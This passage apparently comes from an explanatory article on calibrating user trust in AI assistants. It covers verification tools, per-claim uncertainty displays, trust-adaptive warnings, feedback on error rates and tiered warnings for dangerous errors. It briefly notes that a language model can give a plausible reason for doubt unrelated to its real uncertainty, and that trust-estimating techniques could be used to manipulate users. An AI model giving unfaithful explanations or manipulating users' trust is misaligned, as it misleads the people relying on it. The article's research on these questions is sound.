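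In Li's experiment, a general statement about overconfidence made people reject more good advice along with the bad. With AI, an exact number might work better.

### Making answers easier to check

A false warning wastes less time when the check is faster, so a developer can give more warnings. If a check takes ten seconds instead of a minute, the threshold for warning about a 20-minute error drops from 5% to about 0.8%. The alarm experiments suggest that people will tolerate many false warnings when they can check quickly, as Manzey's students did.

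Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested verification tools with an AI health assistant that gave every participant false information. The 477 participants each sent one prompt and then rated the chatbot's credibility. One group had no way to verify the answer, and another saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button before going on, and a fourth had the option to click one.

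*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State's account of the study, reports that the icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who verified the information were also less likely to accept the false claims, including that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

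People who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so comparing them with those who didn't click can exaggerate the effect of verification. The group that had to click is a fairer test, since its members didn't choose to verify. A bigger limitation is that the chatbot's information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether people who verified a correct answer would have kept trusting it.

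The study also found that people judged the false information more credible when the chatbot's style was more conversational. A developer who makes an assistant friendlier may therefore need better warnings just to keep users as careful as before.

Verification tools also help only the users who open them. Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they could use other chatbots and search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. So people who already trust an assistant too much are the least likely to find its mistakes.

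Yazan also found that people who consulted other AI sources had more accurate answers, while those who used ordinary web search did not. This suggests that a link to a search engine may not be enough, though it doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better check, because people chose their own methods. Users who search must find the right page and judge whether it supports the claim. A tool could help by showing the relevant passage beside the answer.

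In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that most verify answers at least some of the time. They mainly search elsewhere or inspect the sources, and use confidence information from the AI less. In interviews, some people saw this information as a guide to how much to check. Warnings and verification tools may therefore work best together, with the warnings showing which answers are worth checking.

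### Naming the doubtful claim

If one of the 20 claims in a long answer is doubtful, a warning about the whole answer leaves the user to check all 20. A warning attached to the doubtful claim could reduce the work to one check, but only if the system can identify which claim is doubtful.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing doubt. Each of 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these:

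- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain of the word

People who saw shaded words, the most detailed display, agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less outside the chat. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

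Users may have taken unshaded words as safe, or the extra detail may have made the AI seem more careful. The shading reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, and a model can give a high probability to a word that makes the answer false. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, because models are often overconfident in real use too. The three displays also differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the amount of detail may not be the only cause.

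Highlights may work better when they are well placed. In the small study by Kamei and colleagues, highlights that covered every planted error helped people answer more questions correctly. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should test whether their highlights fall on actual errors before showing them to users. A general warning about the whole answer may be safer than a highlight in the wrong place.

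A warning can also give a reason, such as "the dose comes from a 2019 guideline and may have changed", so that the user has something specific to check. If the dose turns out to be right, the user can still see why the assistant gave the warning, which can make the false warning easier to forgive.

Advice on public emergencies supports this. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, states that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened. But it adds that warnings become less effective at prompting early action when a hazard has many false alarms. An agency can explain a false flood alarm afterward, but an assistant that gives dozens of warnings a day would have to include the reason in each warning. That reason also has to be the real one,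 and a language model can produce a plausible reason for doubt that had nothing to do with why it was uncertain.

### Warnings that adapt to the user

The same warning may help a user who trusts an assistant too much and harm one who already trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a system that changes what it shows according to the user's trust in *Adjust for Trust*. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 patients. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

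Trust strongly predicted doctors' next decision. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system gave reasons to believe the AI's advice when trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. The table shows how results at those moments differed from the results of people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence. The ranges cover three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnosis.

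| | Reasons to believe, when trust was low | Reasons to doubt, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Always showing the same explanations was less helpful. Doctors who always saw reasons to believe were less accurate overall. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw reasons to doubt than when they never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine explanations less closely when they always appear, which fits the concern that users learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer.

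Making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even though they received no new information. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

The approach also worked in a 60-person test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When their trust was low, people rejected 44% of right answers, down from 65%. When their trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong answers, down from 56%.

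The main obstacle is that the system needs to know how much a user trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every question, which few people would do in everyday use. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from information such as the AI's recent accuracy, but none of their methods detected high or low trust well (no F1 score was above 0.5, where 1 is perfect). Participants also learned the right answer each time, but users of AI assistants often don't.

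High trust can also be justified, but the system gave reasons for doubt whenever trust was above 8, even if the AI was much more accurate than the user. A better system would compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability on that kind of question.

Adaptive warnings are also inconsistent by design, since two users who get the same answer may see different warnings. If a warning depends on the user's trust, its absence might mean the answer is safe or the user already seems cautious enough. Srinivasan and Thomason avoided some of this confusion by always showing the AI's confidence, so the adaptive explanations added to a signal every user got. They also want developers to tell users when a system is estimating their trust, because the same technique could be used to manipulate people.

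### Showing users the outcomes

Most of these measures depend on users finding out which answers were wrong, as the experiments with repeated advice showed. Schuler reports that people who got feedback after every trial adjusted separately to how often an alarm was correct and how often the absence of an alarm was correct. Over time, their behaviour moved closer to that of an ideal user.

An assistant could give some of this feedback later. For example, a coding agent could report whether a change it had flagged passed its tests. Feedback on unflagged answers is harder to get. With the strict threshold in the illustration, a user would have to check an average of about 46 unflagged answers to find one error.

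Developers are better placed to estimate the error rate of unflagged answers. If experts checked 2,000 of these answers chosen at random, they would expect to find about 44 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about two-thirds of a percentage point. Developers could then tell users the result or change the warning threshold. Checking only the answers that users complain about would not work, because those are mostly errors that someone has already noticed.

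### Rare errors with severe consequences

The threshold rule can conflict with keeping warnings credible when some errors are far worse than others. If a check takes a minute and a dangerous error is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, a warning is worthwhile even when the chance of such an error is only 0.1%. Nearly all warnings at that threshold would be false alarms, which could make people trust all other warnings less.

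Suppose the assistant with the strict threshold also warns about 200 more answers on drug doses, two of which contain a dangerous error. Checking all 200 would take 200 minutes and prevent harm equivalent to losing 2,000 minutes. But if these warnings look the same as the others, the overall PPV falls from 34% to 11%. Users who match probabilities would then check about 11% of the warnings, so they would catch about 3 of the 30 ordinary errors that have a warning, instead of 10, and would probably miss both dangerous ones.

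Separate tiers, with different labels for ordinary and dangerous errors, would protect the ordinary warnings. The graded-alarm experiments support this, since people responded to each level largely according to how often it was true. But the experiments also suggest a problem with the dangerous tier, because only 1% of the drug-dose warnings are true and users who responded by PPV alone would ignore almost all of them.

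The upper tier can work only if people respond to how bad an error would be as well as how likely it is. Some evidence suggests that they do. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students look for a digit in blurred images with the help of a cue. Students lost two points for taking a second look, and gained or lost ten for a right or wrong decision. Half believed they were using an alarm system to screen for cancer, and the other half believed they were using a decision aid to sort two types of tissue.

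Students took second looks more often when they thought the task was cancer screening, although the points were the same. The increase was clear mainly with the cue most prone to false alarms. Perceived danger may therefore help counteract the cry-wolf effect. However, 60% of that cue's positive signals were true, far more than the 1% in the drug-dose example. The colours and wording also differed between the groups. In addition, the whole task seemed dangerous, whereas a tiered system would have to make individual warnings stand out.

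Tiered warnings suit coding agents because the type of action gives some idea of how bad a mistake could be. Most of the practitioners Salerno's team surveyed said they already look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer could let the agent read project files in a sandbox without asking and save interruptions for actions that are hard to undo. A deletion prompt could list the files so the user can check its effect in seconds. The top tier would have to stay small, because a label that appeared on every second request would soon look routine.

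For the rarest and worst errors, safeguards that don't depend on the user's attention may work better. Software could compare each drug dose with a reference table and show a warning only if they differ, which would raise the PPV by removing false warnings. It could also back up data before an agent deletes it, so that a missed warning would do less harm.
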